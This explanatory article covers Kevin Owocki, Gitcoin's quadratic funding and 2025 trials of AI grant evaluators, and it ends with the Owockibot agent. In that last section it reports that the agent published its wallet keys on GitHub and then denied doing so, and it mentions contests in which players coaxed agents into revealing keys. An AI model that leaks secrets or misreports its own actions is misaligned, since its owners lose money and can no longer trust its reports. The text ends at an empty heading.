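# Kevin Owocki on AI agents in public-goods funding

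## Owocki, Gitcoin and the problem of deciding whom to fund

Kevin Owocki is a computer scientist and a co-founder of Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for public goods. A public good is something many people can use whether or not they paid for it. Gitcoin has mostly funded open-source software, especially software related to Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and programs on it can hold and move money. Since late 2024 Owocki has written about and experimented with AI agents that could do part of the work of deciding which public goods to fund. An AI agent here is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as voting or sending money, as well as answer questions. Before Owocki became interested in agents, Gitcoin already had sponsors willing to pay but no easy and trustworthy way to tell which of several hundred projects to fund,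 and he wants agents to solve this problem.

Gitcoin started in 2017 with hackathons and bounties, which are payments for single programming tasks. Crowdfunded grants came in 2019. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, a research agenda by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, some of whom used forum names, reports that the first round distributed $38,000 and the fifteenth $4.4 million. In *Introducing Allo.Capital*, Owocki put the total for the whole platform at over $60 million as of January 2025.

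In 2021 Gitcoin became a DAO, an organisation whose members govern a shared treasury by votes recorded on a blockchain. Owocki gave up his leading role the next year. In *Passing the Torch* (2022) he explained that the founding company was handing the grants programme and the treasury to a new Gitcoin Foundation, and he hoped his exit would encourage a habit of spreading power. He partly returned in 2023, telling Blockworks that he was "not returning as some sort of benevolent dictator" (*Gitcoin's co-founder wants to return from the sidelines*). In January 2025 he left again, on friendly terms, to run Allo.Capital, a spin-off that built tools for distributing money over blockchains.

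Owocki wrote in *Composting Gitcoin 2.0* (2025) that Gitcoin never became profitable in its DAO years, and that decisions that needed hours or days took months. The grants software that was in demand in 2021 no longer had a market in 2024 and 2025. In August 2025 the outgoing interim director proposed him as "Leader of Gitcoin" in *The final boss of Passing the Torch*. Owocki specified that he would be executive director of the foundation, while the DAO would keep its own leadership and a colleague would continue to run the grants programme. Gitcoin's voting page shows 73.5% of the voting tokens in favour, 26.5% abstaining and almost none against. Owocki was at Allo.Capital during the spring 2025 grants round and back at the head of the foundation for the autumn round.

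### Quadratic funding

A Gitcoin round begins with a matching pool, which is money from foundations, NGOs and corporations that Gitcoin adds to individuals' donations. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), staff vet a fixed list of projects, the public donates for a set period, and Gitcoin then divides the pool, usually between $50,000 and $200,000, based on those donations. Matching dollar for dollar would be simplest, but it would let the richest donors direct the sponsors' money as well as their own.

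Gitcoin instead adopted quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published in 2019 with Zoë Hitzig and the economist Glen Weyl. The idea is theirs, and Owocki's part was to put it to work. For each project one takes the square root of every donation, adds up the roots, and squares the sum:

weight = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Suppose two projects each raise $100, the first from 100 donors giving $1 each and the second from a single donor. The square roots of the first project's donations add up to 100, so its weight is 10,000. The second project's only root is 10, so its weight is 100. If they share a matching pool of $10,000 in proportion to weight, the first receives about $9,901 and the second about $99. Owocki used the same example in an interview, Blockworks' *Kevin Owocki on building a 'pro-topian' future for blockchains*, but put the first project's share at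 95%, a little less than the formula gives. Gitcoin's version subtracts the direct donations from each weight before scaling the remainder to fit the pool, which leaves the first project with a claim of 9,900 and the second with none.

The formula follows from an argument about free riding. Somebody who donates to a public good bears the whole cost of the donation but gets only a small part of the benefit, so people give too little. Under the quadratic rule, one more dollar from a donor raises the project's funding, at the margin, by the sum of everyone's roots divided by that donor's own root. For one of the hundred small donors above, that is $100. A self-interested donor keeps giving until the extra funding from his next dollar is worth only a dollar to him. At that point, his benefit from one more dollar of *funding* equals his own root divided by the sum of the roots. These fractions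 add up to one across all donors, so a further dollar of funding would bring them a dollar's worth of good in total. A planner who counted everybody's welfare equally would stop there. The only Nash equilibrium (a state in which nobody gains by changing his own donation alone) is therefore also the one with the greatest total welfare.

The proof assumes a sponsor who pays whatever the formula requires, but real sponsors set a budget. For the hundred $1 donors in the example, the formula requires $9,900. Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, analyzed Gitcoin data and found that donors exhausted the matching funds early in the rounds. The funds ran out faster because donors tended to spread small sums over many projects. Ten dollars to one project adds about 3.2 to its sum of roots, while a dollar to each of ten projects adds 10 across them. Pasquini also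 found considerable reciprocal backing, which could be a sign that people were trading donations to get the match. The welfare theorem is therefore a reason to have tried the rule, but it does not show that the money in any particular Gitcoin round was well spent.

A worse weakness is that donors can cheat. Suppose the lone donor in the example opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each. The square roots of his donations now add up to 100 instead of 10, so his project's weight rises from 100 to 10,000. He still spends $100, but his project's share of the $10,000 pool rises from $99 to $5,000, at the expense of a project with a hundred real supporters. If the project is his own, he also gets the $100 back. This is a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many people to gain extra votes or matching money. Because the rule rewards having many donors, it works only as well as the organiser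 can tell which accounts belong to different people.

In Gitcoin's June 2022 round, analysts classed 16,000 of 44,000 contributors as Sybils, according to *Gitcoin Grants Rounds*, a history on Gitcoin's forum that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from the forum's old posts. Gitcoin's later defences included Passport, an identity check that makes it harder to pass off extra accounts as separate people, and cluster-matching, a variant of the formula that gives less weight to donors with similar giving patterns. Owocki told Blockworks that he was focused on Sybil resistance. He placed quadratic funding between "one token, one vote", where influence depends on money, and "one human, one vote". The closer a system is to "one human, one vote", the more it needs a reliable way to count people.

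### The work of judging projects

Even a round without fraud only adds up donors' opinions, and donors still have to form them. The December 2021 round had about 1,800 grants, according to the forum history, so a donor who spent ten minutes on each would have needed 300 hours. Hardly anyone does that to give a few dollars, and staying uninformed is sensible because one person's donation barely changes the result. dwddao and colleagues list this "rational ignorance" among the reasons to doubt a rule that merely sums preferences, along with the fact that projects know far more about themselves than donors do.

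People who cannot study the list choose names they know. In a round of late 2021, community members complained that a single grant had taken about 65% of the matching money in its category, and Gitcoin's next round capped what one project could draw at 2.5%. A cap does not help projects that few people have heard of, most obviously infrastructure. Thousands of applications may rely on a code library whose name their users never see, so a rule that counts donors will give it little, however much would break without it. Buterin's Deep Funding, in which competing AI models estimate how much credit each project deserves, was meant to address such hidden dependencies.

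Retroactive funding is another way to make judging easier. The funder pays for work already done, on the reasoning that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, has given out more than 71 million of its tokens this way over four rounds. According to dwddao and colleagues, the 24 appointed voters in the first round still could not separate projects with a large effect from those with a modest one. By the third round, voters had more to read than they could take in. The organisers then had them work from numerical metrics, which reduced the load but favoured projects whose effects are easy to measure.

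Taking the median of voters' scores protects a round against a few voters with a conflict of interest, but it also narrows the differences in funding between projects. In Optimism's case, the top 1% of projects received only six times as much as the median project. Averages preserve those differences but are easier to manipulate.

Experts could do the reading that the crowd will not, but a panel concentrates power in people nobody elected. In this period, Owocki himself complained mostly about the time and money that allocation takes. When he announced his *Onchain Capital Allocation Handbook* (2024), he wrote that governments and grant-makers spend vast amounts of both working out how to allocate. By March 2026, in *AI Agents and Public Goods*, he was calling public-goods funding "at its core, an information problem", one too large for human minds.

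### How AI came into it

AI entered Owocki's thinking about funding late and quickly. On 12 November 2024 he spoke at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, in Bangkok. In the abstract of his talk, *Onchain Capital Allocation*, he described the way society allocates money as inefficient and opaque and proposed blockchain tools as the solution, but did not mention AI.

Four weeks later Gitcoin was discussing an AI allocator, a system that recommends or decides how to divide funding between projects, with ai16z, a DAO whose open-source framework Eliza makes it easy to launch agents. The DAO's treasury had just doubled to $16 million, and it wanted to reward the 120 to 250 contributors it had gained within months. Notes of the meeting on 11 December, which elizaOS published in *Green Pill Ai Agents & DAOs*, describe ai16z's two existing tools. One scored people's code contributions on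 GitHub, and the other used a language model to rate the sentiment of messages on the chat service Discord. The new proposal was an agent that would watch the chat and recommend whom to send tokens to. Participants worried that people would game any measure based on chat, and they considered changing the formula over time. They also wanted to compare the agent's choices with those of quadratic funding. Their worry is a form of the Sybil problem, since contributors could write extra messages to raise their scores, much as donors can invent identities when the number of donors counts. The notes mention Gitcoin but not Owocki, so they are evidence of what the organisation was exploring. His personal link is a follow-up episode of the Green Pill podcast, which he hosts, with two of ai16z's leading figures.

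Owocki himself wanted agents at this point to design the rules of funding rounds, but not yet to hand out the money. In *Regen AI Agent Swarms*, a forum thread from around the turn of the year, he invited readers to launch agents trained on books by writers from "regen", the part of the crypto world that wants blockchains to serve social and environmental ends. A thousand such agents would talk to one another around the clock to invent funding mechanisms and write the software for them. His model was Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had become a millionaire on paper in 2024 after an anonymous developer launched a joke cryptocurrency around its posts.

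In the same thread, Owocki asked ChatGPT for the best case for and against the idea and posted its answer. The objections were that agents might pursue a stand-in for the public good, that outsiders might manipulate them, and that people might not accept what the agents produced. The answer also recommended keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI system's consequential actions. Owocki's next post did not address these points. It described a swarm that would be "smarter than vitalik" and would in time build funding tools by itself.

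The swarm became InfiniteRegen.AI, which Owocki listed among Allo.Capital's early products in January 2025. When he announced the company's closure in 2026, he wrote that this product and three others had been interesting but had found neither a market nor revenue that could grow. This commercial result does not show whether the agents ever came up with a funding mechanism worth using, and Owocki's account of the closure does not mention one.

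*The Networked Firm*, a book Owocki wrote with Daniel Stringer and Daniel Ospina, gives the broadest version of his thinking from this period. Allo.Capital released it in November 2025. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why companies exist, which is that finding partners, bargaining with them and holding them to their word on the open market often costs more than hiring people and directing them. Owocki and colleagues argue that AI collapses the cost of cognition and blockchains collapse the cost of trust, so loose networks of people, agents and software can do what used to require a hierarchy. In a grants round, a model could read all 1,800 applications for very little money, and a program on a blockchain could pay out by rules anyone can inspect, so donors would not need to rely on a treasurer's honesty.

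The book uses Gitcoin as an example of a network that allocates well, but in *Composting Gitcoin 2.0* Owocki wrote that its DAO had delivered worse software than its competitors, more slowly and at a much higher price. He blamed this on copying a company's structure onto a blockchain. That may be right, but it would mean that the trust that blockchains make easy had not been enough to produce the better kind of organisation. That trust is also limited, because a blockchain can prove that a hundred accounts each sent a dollar but not that they belong to a hundred different people.

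More analysis may also fail to settle disagreements about values. One DAO member might want to fund a security library while another prefers a course for newcomers. A model that reads everything can correct them about how many programs use the library or how many students finish the course, but they may accept every correction and still disagree about how much helping a newcomer is worth compared with making code safer. Under quadratic funding, donors decide this together, if clumsily, by giving their own money. With an AI allocator, whoever writes the instructions or picks the examples the model has to match decides it. ChatGPT's list also included the point that defining "good" allocation for an agent involves a value judgement, which can bring in the designers' biases.

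## Gitcoin's 2025 trials of AI evaluators

In 2025, people in and around Gitcoin began testing AI allocators in real funding rounds. Owocki paid for one trial and helped pay for another. Most of the trials were based on an idea of Vitalik Buterin's that started with Deep Funding, which he conceived and financed in late 2024.

### Deep Funding

Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) presents Buterin's scheme as a way to ask how much of the credit for one piece of software belongs to another that it relies on, a narrower question than the hard one of how much a code library has contributed to humanity. The scheme starts with a graph of about 40,000 such dependencies across Ethereum's open-source software, according to Gitcoin's *AI and Autonomous Funding*. Each dependency gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights for each project's dependencies add up to 1. Each project also gets an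 originality score, the share of the credit it keeps for its own work. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is a modified copy of Chromium, and 0.8 for the programming language Solidity, which aims to depend on little else. Money that enters at the top of the graph can then flow down to libraries that no donor has heard of.

People could never fill in 40,000 weights by hand, so anyone may enter a model that proposes all of them. Human jurors compare only a sample, judging whether A or B is more important to C and by how much. The models that come closest to the jurors' answers then set all the weights, including those no juror considered. In *Distilled Human Judgment*, the head of the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods compared this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments and grades only 100. Several AI graders mark all 1,000,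 and the one that best matches the teacher's 100 grades decides the rest. The entrants don't know which 100 the teacher has graded, so they have to grade all 1,000 carefully.

In a February 2025 essay, Buterin described this division of labour as "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel". He put up $250,000, of which $170,000 was for the open-source projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for the best open-source entries. Owocki's company, Allo.Capital, collaborated on the scheme, but Owocki neither devised the mechanism nor provided this money.

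The contest scored models on ratios. duemelin, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, wrote out the rule, which for each comparison is

error = (ln(model's ratio) − ln(juror's ratio))²

and the model's score is the average over all comparisons. Suppose the jurors rate A at four times B. A model whose weights put the ratio at 2 to 1 has an error of (0.69 − 1.39)², or 0.48. One that puts it at 5 to 1 has an error of 0.05. Because of the logarithms, a model that doubles the jurors' ratio loses exactly as much as one that halves it, and getting the order wrong costs far more. A model that rated B at twice A would have an error of 4.3.

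This rule can only be as good as the answers it scores against. In *Deepfunding Jury Analysis*, kronosapiens (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. For the dependencies further down the graph, two jurors who saw the same pair picked the same winner 89% of the time. For Ethereum's core projects, the rate was only 63% over 60 pairs, which is barely distinguishable from chance. kronosapiens considered the method ready for wider use and found little sign that jurors decided better when they thought for longer. The agreement rates support that optimism more for the dependencies than for the core projects, whose weights determine how much money reaches everything below them.

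Jurors were even worse at saying how much better one project was. duemelin searched for the weights that best fitted 374 of their answers and still had an average error of 4.22, which corresponds to missing the juror's ratio by a factor of nearly eight. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' software, reported in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median juror's multiplier was 5, while the weights that best reconciled all the answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity at 999 times the value of Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Once Niemerg reconciled that answer with the others, Solidity was due about a quarter of all the funding, and nobody knows whether the juror intended this. Under the squared rule, a model that put the same pair at 5 to 1 would have an error of 28 on that answer, about the same as its total error on 58 answers that were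 each off by a factor of two.

The trial was much smaller than originally planned. By spring 2025 the graph had about 4,300 repositories, where projects keep their code online, but the contest that closed that autumn covered only 45 core ones and drew 30 entries. The organisers' update, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, says they used the winning model to divide funds among the 45, but it also calls the later GG24 round the first use of deep funding to distribute money.

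The data engineer David Gasquez, one of the entrants, describes his method in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*. He had nine language models look up the repositories and compare them in pairs. This method used no juror data and led the public leaderboard for most of the contest, so language models can come close to the average judgment of a group of Ethereum experts. But Gasquez also found that fitting weights to the published juror answers would have earned a place in the top three. That shortcut can't set weights for projects that no juror has compared, and Deep Funding exists to set weights for thousands of those. The contest covered only 45 well-known repositories, so it did not test that ability. Gasquez also recalculated the weights with each juror removed in turn. Removing one juror, who had made 17 of the 407 comparisons, shifted the weights by a third on average.

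### DeepGov and its AI politicians

DeepGov, an offshoot of Deep Funding, ran in April 2025 during the 23rd Gitcoin Grants round (GG23). It had people steer AI evaluators by choosing between political values, rather than by comparing projects as Deep Funding's jurors do. Owocki paid for this trial. The announcement, *GG23 DeepGov*, credits him with a $25,000 fund and thanks him and two others for encouraging the experiment. The organisers drew on the campaign of Takahiro Anno, who had run for office in Japan with AI assistance.

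The organisers first surveyed Gitcoin's community with Polis, a tool that groups people by which short statements they agree with. They reported in *DeepGov* that participants broadly agreed that projects should benefit many people, demonstrate their results and give back to other public goods. Participants split over whether cost-effectiveness should be the main criterion and, to the organisers' surprise, over whether community participation in decisions should be a priority. The survey found three groups of opinion, which the organisers matched to three "AI politicians". Panda the Regenerator prioritised ecological balance and a fair spread between regions, Luna the Open Source Capitalist prioritised efficiency and measurable results, and Grant the Gitcoin Communist prioritised equity and collective benefit.

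The announcement inviting people to take the survey had already named all three. The community could therefore influence what each candidate believed, but it had little say in which ideologies the candidates represented. A forum reader asked where the decentralist candidate was.

Each politician had a written constitution. The organisers spoke of training the agents on these documents, but their work plan, *DeepGov GG23*, describes a simpler plan to give a language model general instructions, the constitution, information about the round and one project's application, and ask for a score with reasons. The agents read every application in the round's open-source software category, and the organisers published the reviews and each agent's proposed division of the money. Readers could compare how the same project was judged under three sets of values. This is the most useful feature of the design,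 because a single AI evaluator also has values, but readers have nothing to compare them with.

*DeepGov Phase 3* then invited anyone with a high enough Gitcoin Passport score to vote for the agent that should look after the $25,000 pool. Voters began with 100 credits and got five more for every dollar they had ever donated through Gitcoin. In quadratic voting, casting n votes for one candidate requires n² credits, so a newcomer could cast 10 votes and somebody who had donated $1,000 could cast 71. An early draft, also titled *GG23 DeepGov*, called this bribing the agent, except that the bribe funds public goods. Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of wealth but does not remove it, and that advantage would have helped decide which values the AI applied.

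The organisers extended voting to 4 May and planned to pay out the pool according to the result. *DeepGov DebateArena*, a follow-up proposal, cites more than 820 chat messages in one week as a sign of success, but it names no winner and mentions no payment from Owocki's fund. The AI politicians did allocate a smaller sum, a $6,000 bonus pool from another GG23 round.

### The Regen Coordination round

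That other round was for "regen" projects. Bryant and Aiyeloja (2025), in *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective*, report that 579 donors gave $10,817 to 50 projects, on top of a matching pool of $96,000. Half of the main $90,000 followed Gitcoin's usual cluster-matching formula. The other half depended on an impact score that AI helped produce for each project.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 each read the projects' applications and activity reports, then wrote an evaluation of every project and scored it from 1 to 10 on five criteria, such as local ecological and economic impact and results relative to past funding. Each evaluation began in a fresh session, so neither model had access to the other's work or its own earlier reviews. At least three people from the organising groups then reviewed each project. The payout used the average of these human scores,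 so the AI evaluations affected it only through the reviewers' judgment of them.

Bryant and Aiyeloja link to the individual scores but don't report a rate of agreement between the models and the reviewers. Even a high rate would be hard to interpret, because the reviewers started from the AI's evaluations and may have kept their scores close to the AI's. Measuring how well the models evaluate projects would require some reviewers to score those projects without seeing the AI reports.

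Under the mixed formula, some projects with few donors and high scores received much more than donations alone would have given them, and a few popular projects with low scores received less. The formula also flattened the distribution. The top project got under $4,000, when an equal split would have given each project $1,800. Some flattening is expected when funding is proportional to scores on a ten-point scale, since a project with an 8 gets only a third more than one with a 6. The organisers thought they might have under-rewarded the best projects.

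They declared AI-assisted evaluation "ready" but described the process as manual and slow. They had to scrape data, test prompts, run every project through both models separately and copy the scores into a spreadsheet. The nine people who filled in this round's feedback form rated the outcome's fairness at 4.3 out of 5. Across this round and two regional ones, some respondents complained that the evaluation favoured people who could describe their work in technical language and metrics over people doing the work on the ground. Others raised possible conflicts of interest among the reviewers and asked for equal treatment of projects that chose not to use AI.

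The Mediterranean regional round divided $10,000 by the same method. Two of its five criteria rewarded the adoption of blockchain tools, so projects new to those tools scored low, and the organisers concluded that they needed their own criteria. A more capable model would not have helped, because it would have applied the same criteria.

Owocki's role was financial. Bryant and Aiyeloja thank him as one of the backers of the global and regional rounds, and the Mediterranean organisers list him as a sponsor.

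### Predicting the crowd

GG23 also included a contest in which AI did not affect how funding was distributed. Data scientists had 36 hours, between the close of applications and the start of donations, to predict how $1.5 million would be divided among the projects. Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation each paid half of the $10,000 in prizes. Owocki has no role in the published account, *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*.

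Eleven models competed and were scored by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between each project's predicted and actual result. Gasquez won with 0.016, and the last-placed model scored 0.034. The chief technology officer of Pond, the contest platform, estimated that random guessing would score about 0.04. The winner clearly did better than chance, but chance is a weak baseline for a recurring programme. A more informative baseline would have been the error from predicting that every returning project would get the same share as in the previous round.

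The organisers suggested that a funder could use such a model instead of holding a round, or fall back on its list if a Sybil attack spoiled the donations. Both ideas assume that the crowd's allocation is right, but low error shows only that a model predicts that allocation well. The best predictors of a project's funding included how many people had donated to it before, how much each had given and how much favourable attention it was attracting. A model that learns from these can accurately reproduce the crowd's preference for familiar names. If a project had profited from fake accounts in every earlier round, a perfect model would predict that it would do so again.

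When someone on the forum asked how low the error would have to be for funders to want this, the organisers replied that error could sometimes be "a feature and not a bug", because a popular but ineffective project might do well with voters and badly with the models. The models would need some evidence of effectiveness to detect this, and the features highlighted in the retrospective mostly measure popularity. A large gap between forecast and result is still a sensible reason to look at a project more closely, since it may point to fraud or to a newcomer that deserved its sudden support.

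### AI in GG24

Owocki was back at Gitcoin by the autumn round, GG24. One of the round's programmes used AI much as the regen round had. *GG24 Solutions Development Grants Retrospective* (LuukDAO, 2025) describes up to $155,000 in grants for 19 projects working on the United Nations' development goals, paid in stages as they reached milestones. The programme selected projects using both human evaluation and AI-assisted analysis.

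AI had much more influence in the $350,000 Deep Funding round for developer tools and infrastructure, which Devansh Mehta, Clément Lesaege and Allan Niemerg ran. It affected which projects could take part as well as how much funding each received. The organisers carried over 44 repositories from the trial run and collected 201 others. The model that had won the trial picked the top 80 of the new ones, and the organisers cut these to 53 by removing inactive repositories and apps. They then added their own repository, for a total of 98.

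A prediction market was to divide the money. For each repository, traders can buy a token that later pays out according to the share of credit the jurors give that repository. If the token costs 3 cents and the jurors decide on 5%, the buyer makes 2 cents, so traders who think a project is undervalued buy its token and push the price up. The prices, which add up to 1, become the funding shares. Further markets set each project's originality score and the weights of its dependencies. In the organisers' example, a project with a weight of 0.1 is due $35,000, and with an originality score of 80% it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies. Jurors need to settle only some of these further markets. Yeung and colleagues explain that traders do not know in advance which ones, so they have to try to price all of them accurately.

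The market is also supposed to punish cheating, since a project that buys its own tokens to inflate its share will lose money to better-informed traders when the jurors give their verdict. But the project also receives the grant, so manipulation might still pay, as Gasquez pointed out in *Deep Funding*. One extra percentage point of the pool is worth $3,500, so a project profits from inflating its share by a point if it loses less than that on the trades. Moving the price and holding it there would be expensive in a busy market, but model builders had placed only about $1,500 in trades when the organisers published their update. Gitcoin's guide to the round allows the evaluators' judgment to override the market if there are signs of manipulation.

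With so little trading, the prices probably depended heavily on their starting values, which came from the winning model in the trial run. The human check was also weak. Buterin reposted Verdict, Niemerg's new app for jurors, but only about 20 people completed the full set of questions. Most of the useful answers came from personal requests, and almost all those about dependencies came from Mehta sitting down with the software's maintainers. Niemerg concluded that better software could not make up for a lack of motivation, and proposed requiring projects to take part in the judging before they could be paid.

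Verdict also blurred the line between the AI engine and the human steering wheel. To help jurors with unfamiliar projects, it showed them AI-written summaries, which they liked, and AI recommendations with suggested multipliers. Niemerg based the recommendations on weights Gasquez built, and instructed the language model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Jurors were free to disagree, but if they leaned towards the suggestions, models that resembled Gasquez's would look accurate partly because the jurors had seen what such a model would answer. A committee of three, including Mehta, then decided which of the jurors' answers would count.

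Participants had other complaints. Gasquez wrote that entering the market early mattered more than having a good model, and that this could drive good modellers away. In the trial, the formula for combining the jurors' answers had given 30% of the credit to the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals, which jurors themselves found unreasonable. duemelin's least-squares fit, on part of the same data, gave it 17%. The choice of formula can change how a great deal of money is divided, and Gasquez wanted a clearer process for choosing it.

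Another entrant, i-anasop, reported a more basic problem in the contest thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. The jurors' weights had a slight *negative* correlation (−0.13) with a standard measure of how much other software relies on a repository. The jurors gave most credit to the programs that run Ethereum and to its specifications, on which little other code depends, and only moderate credit to a cryptography library that 26 of the repositories use. They may well be right about what matters most, but Deep Funding was supposed to fund hidden dependencies. Because its jurors favoured well-known projects at this level of the graph, the originality scores and the lower markets would have to direct money to those dependencies.

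When the organisers published their update, two widely used programs, Foundry and go-ethereum, led the market with 3.3% and 3.1%, or roughly $11,000 each before any share for their dependencies. These figures were provisional because the round was to stay open until the end of the next one, GG25, when the organisers would publish the evaluations, settle the traders' bets and fix the payments. Even final figures would not answer another of Gasquez's objections, that nobody has specified a test the weights could fail. The scoring rule measures how closely a model matches the jurors, but nothing measures the jurors' own accuracy.

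## Owockibot: an AI agent given its own money

Owockibot, launched in early 2026, had its own funds to spend, unlike the AI models in Gitcoin's 2025 trials, which helped to divide money they did not hold. Owocki's *AI & Autonomous Funding* (2026) places AI funding systems on a spectrum, from those that supply information for people to use in making decisions to those in which a model makes binding funding decisions with very little oversight. In *AI Agents and Public Goods*, Owocki expected agents to become "autonomous actors with their own wallets, reputations, and decision-making capabilities".

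Giving an agent money is technically easy on a blockchain. A bank account needs a legal owner, but any person or program can spend from a cryptocurrency account if they have its secret key, a long number used to sign each payment. Anyone who copies the key can also spend the money, and the owner usually cannot reverse the payment.

An agent with a wallet could be a donor, a buyer of work or a grantee, and each role would raise a different concern for a funder. With a donor agent, the concern is how well it picks projects. In a quadratic round it also makes Sybil attacks easier, and Owocki warned in the same essay that agents can produce convincing fake identities in bulk. An agent that buys work has to describe a task, check the result and pay for it. Checking is the hard part, since sellers who learn what the agent looks for can deliver useless work that passes. An agent that receives a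 grant promises work in return, and the funder needs to know which person controls its wallet and will answer for it if the work never arrives.

### Bounties and a token

Owockibot was mainly a buyer. Cryptopolitan's *Can AI agents protect private keys?* (2026) describes a bot that was supposed to build apps and collect user feedback, with a treasury to spend on app-related tasks. The project aimed to build a new community of app developers and testers. Cryptopolitan attributes it to the creators of Gitcoin but does not identify who supplied the treasury, so Owocki's own financial role is unclear. Kryll's *Owockibot Audit Report*, a crypto vendor's profile of the project, also names a "Super modular team" as co-founder. It presents Owockibot as a laboratory for software that finds work, does it and manages money without human intervention.

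The project's most practical product was a bounty board, a return to the kind of business Gitcoin started with in 2017. "Creators" posted tasks in coding, technical writing and design, and AI agents called "hunters" claimed and completed them for pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Kryll reports more than 100 bounties averaging about $56, or roughly $5,600 in all. Zerion's token listing, *owockibot*, has the same description word for word, so it does not corroborate the figures. Kryll also lists the token's circulating supply as 123, while Zerion lists 100 billion, which is a reason to treat Kryll's other numbers with care. The bounty figures cover the whole board, and Kryll does not separate the tasks Owockibot posted from those of other creators. The figures also don't show whether anybody used the work.

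On 5 February 2026, the bot's GitHub account, owocki-bot (2026), posted a homepage mock-up and later, within 42 minutes, draft specifications for a reputation system between agents, a referral scheme and weekly payouts based on activity. The drafts show how quickly an agent can produce plans, but not that anyone built these systems.

Owockibot also launched a token on Base, a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum. Cryptopolitan counted a little over 1,400 wallets holding it and less than $300,000 available for trading, all in a single market. Since the bounties paid in USDC, the work created no obvious need for the token. Buyers were mostly betting that others would want it later.

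### The leaked keys

In early February 2026 the agent published the secret keys to its hot wallet in several public places, including a GitHub repository, and denied having done it. A hot wallet is an account whose key is stored on an internet-connected system. The leak cost the project about $2,100. According to Cryptopolitan, the loss was small because the bot held only a limited amount of money. That would have paid for about 37 bounties at the average price Kryll reports.

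Cryptopolitan describes contests from the previous year in which players paid to chat with an agent and tried to persuade it to give up its keys. The contests had suggested that a language model that has access to a secret will eventually reveal it. Owockibot's makers still deployed it quickly, without thorough security, and left some sensitive information in plain text. When Cryptopolitan reported the case, exactly how the keys had reached GitHub was unknown.

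The denial matters at least as much as the leak to anyone who wants to leave money with an agent. It may not have been a lie, since a language model often has no record of what it did in an earlier session and will still answer confidently. Either way, the owner cannot rely on the agent's word to find out whether the money is safe. In this case, the agent's statement could be checked against the repository and the blockchain. An owner needs such outside records, and a person or program that reads them, before something goes wrong.

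Owockibot therefore tested whether an agent could keep money safe and report truthfully on its own actions, and it failed at both. The leak is weak evidence of how well an AI allocates grants, since a model could be excellent at comparing code libraries and still publish its keys. Testing Owockibot's purchases would have required comparing the work it bought with what a human manager bought for the same money.

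The team disconnected the bot, stopped its cryptocurrency activity and announced that it would not get internet access. According to Kryll, a vendor, Owocki halted these operations to rebuild the system with a "security-first" approach, but Kryll gives no technical details. Owocki's essay of 5 March discusses whether responsibility for an agent's bad funding decision should fall on its developers, the DAO that deployed it or the community that set its limits, but does not mention Owockibot. The following month, in *Human–AI Coordination* (2026), he argued for keeping humans in the loop.

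Cutting an agent off from the internet makes a leak less likely, but it also stops the agent from posting tasks or paying for them. A less drastic solution is to keep the key where the model cannot read it. Delaroche (2025), an architect at Google Cloud, had already argued that how practical such agents are depends on who hosts them and who holds the key. On 11 February Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released wallets for agents that keep the key on Coinbase's infrastructure. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports that these wallets also cap each payment and the total an agent can spend in a session. An agent with one of these wallets is roughly like an employee with a company card. It cannot leak the key, but the owner has to trust Coinbase, and the agent can still waste whatever the cap allows.

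Owockibot lost much less than Lobstar Wilde, another agent, which lost $450,000 later in February. Its creator, pashpashpash, wrote in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (2026) that the loss was not the result of an exploit or a prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an outsider's instructions).

### What became of the bot

Cryptopolitan wrote on 9 February that the experiment had ended five days after the leak. If that is right, the leak happened by 4 February, and the bot's account was still posting its plans for a reputation system at least a day later. Kryll describes the end as a halt for rebuilding. Both reports could be true if the agent lost its wallet while the project around it continued.

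On 2 March, The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Owockibot creates always-on marketplace with Gitcoin-style coordination tools* (2026) described a USDC bounty marketplace in the present tense. Its features included quadratic funding, automatic grading of submitted work and staking (locking up tokens). The item is short, unsigned and written like an advertisement, and it reports no completed bounties, so it is better evidence of a relaunch or an announced plan than of actual business. An agent without internet access could not have run such a marketplace, so either the team had relaxed that restriction by then or people and ordinary software were doing the work.

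That item is the last dated report of the marketplace. Zerion still listed the token in July 2026, with a total market value of about $56,500, but a token can trade long after its project has stopped. The public record indicates a pause in February and some form of bounty project in March, but it doesn't establish that Owockibot is still running or that it ever got a wallet back.

Some token holders called the affair a new form of "rug pull", a scheme in which promoters sell a token and then abandon it or take the money. Kryll links the fall in the token's price to the leak, while Cryptopolitan reports only that the token crashed soon after launch. Neither presents evidence that insiders profited. Even without fraud, token holders may together have lost much more than the $2,100 taken from the wallet. The bot had warned that it was experimental and might stop at any moment. Cryptopolitan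 reports no reply from Owocki to the rug-pull accusation.

### Payments and reputations for agents

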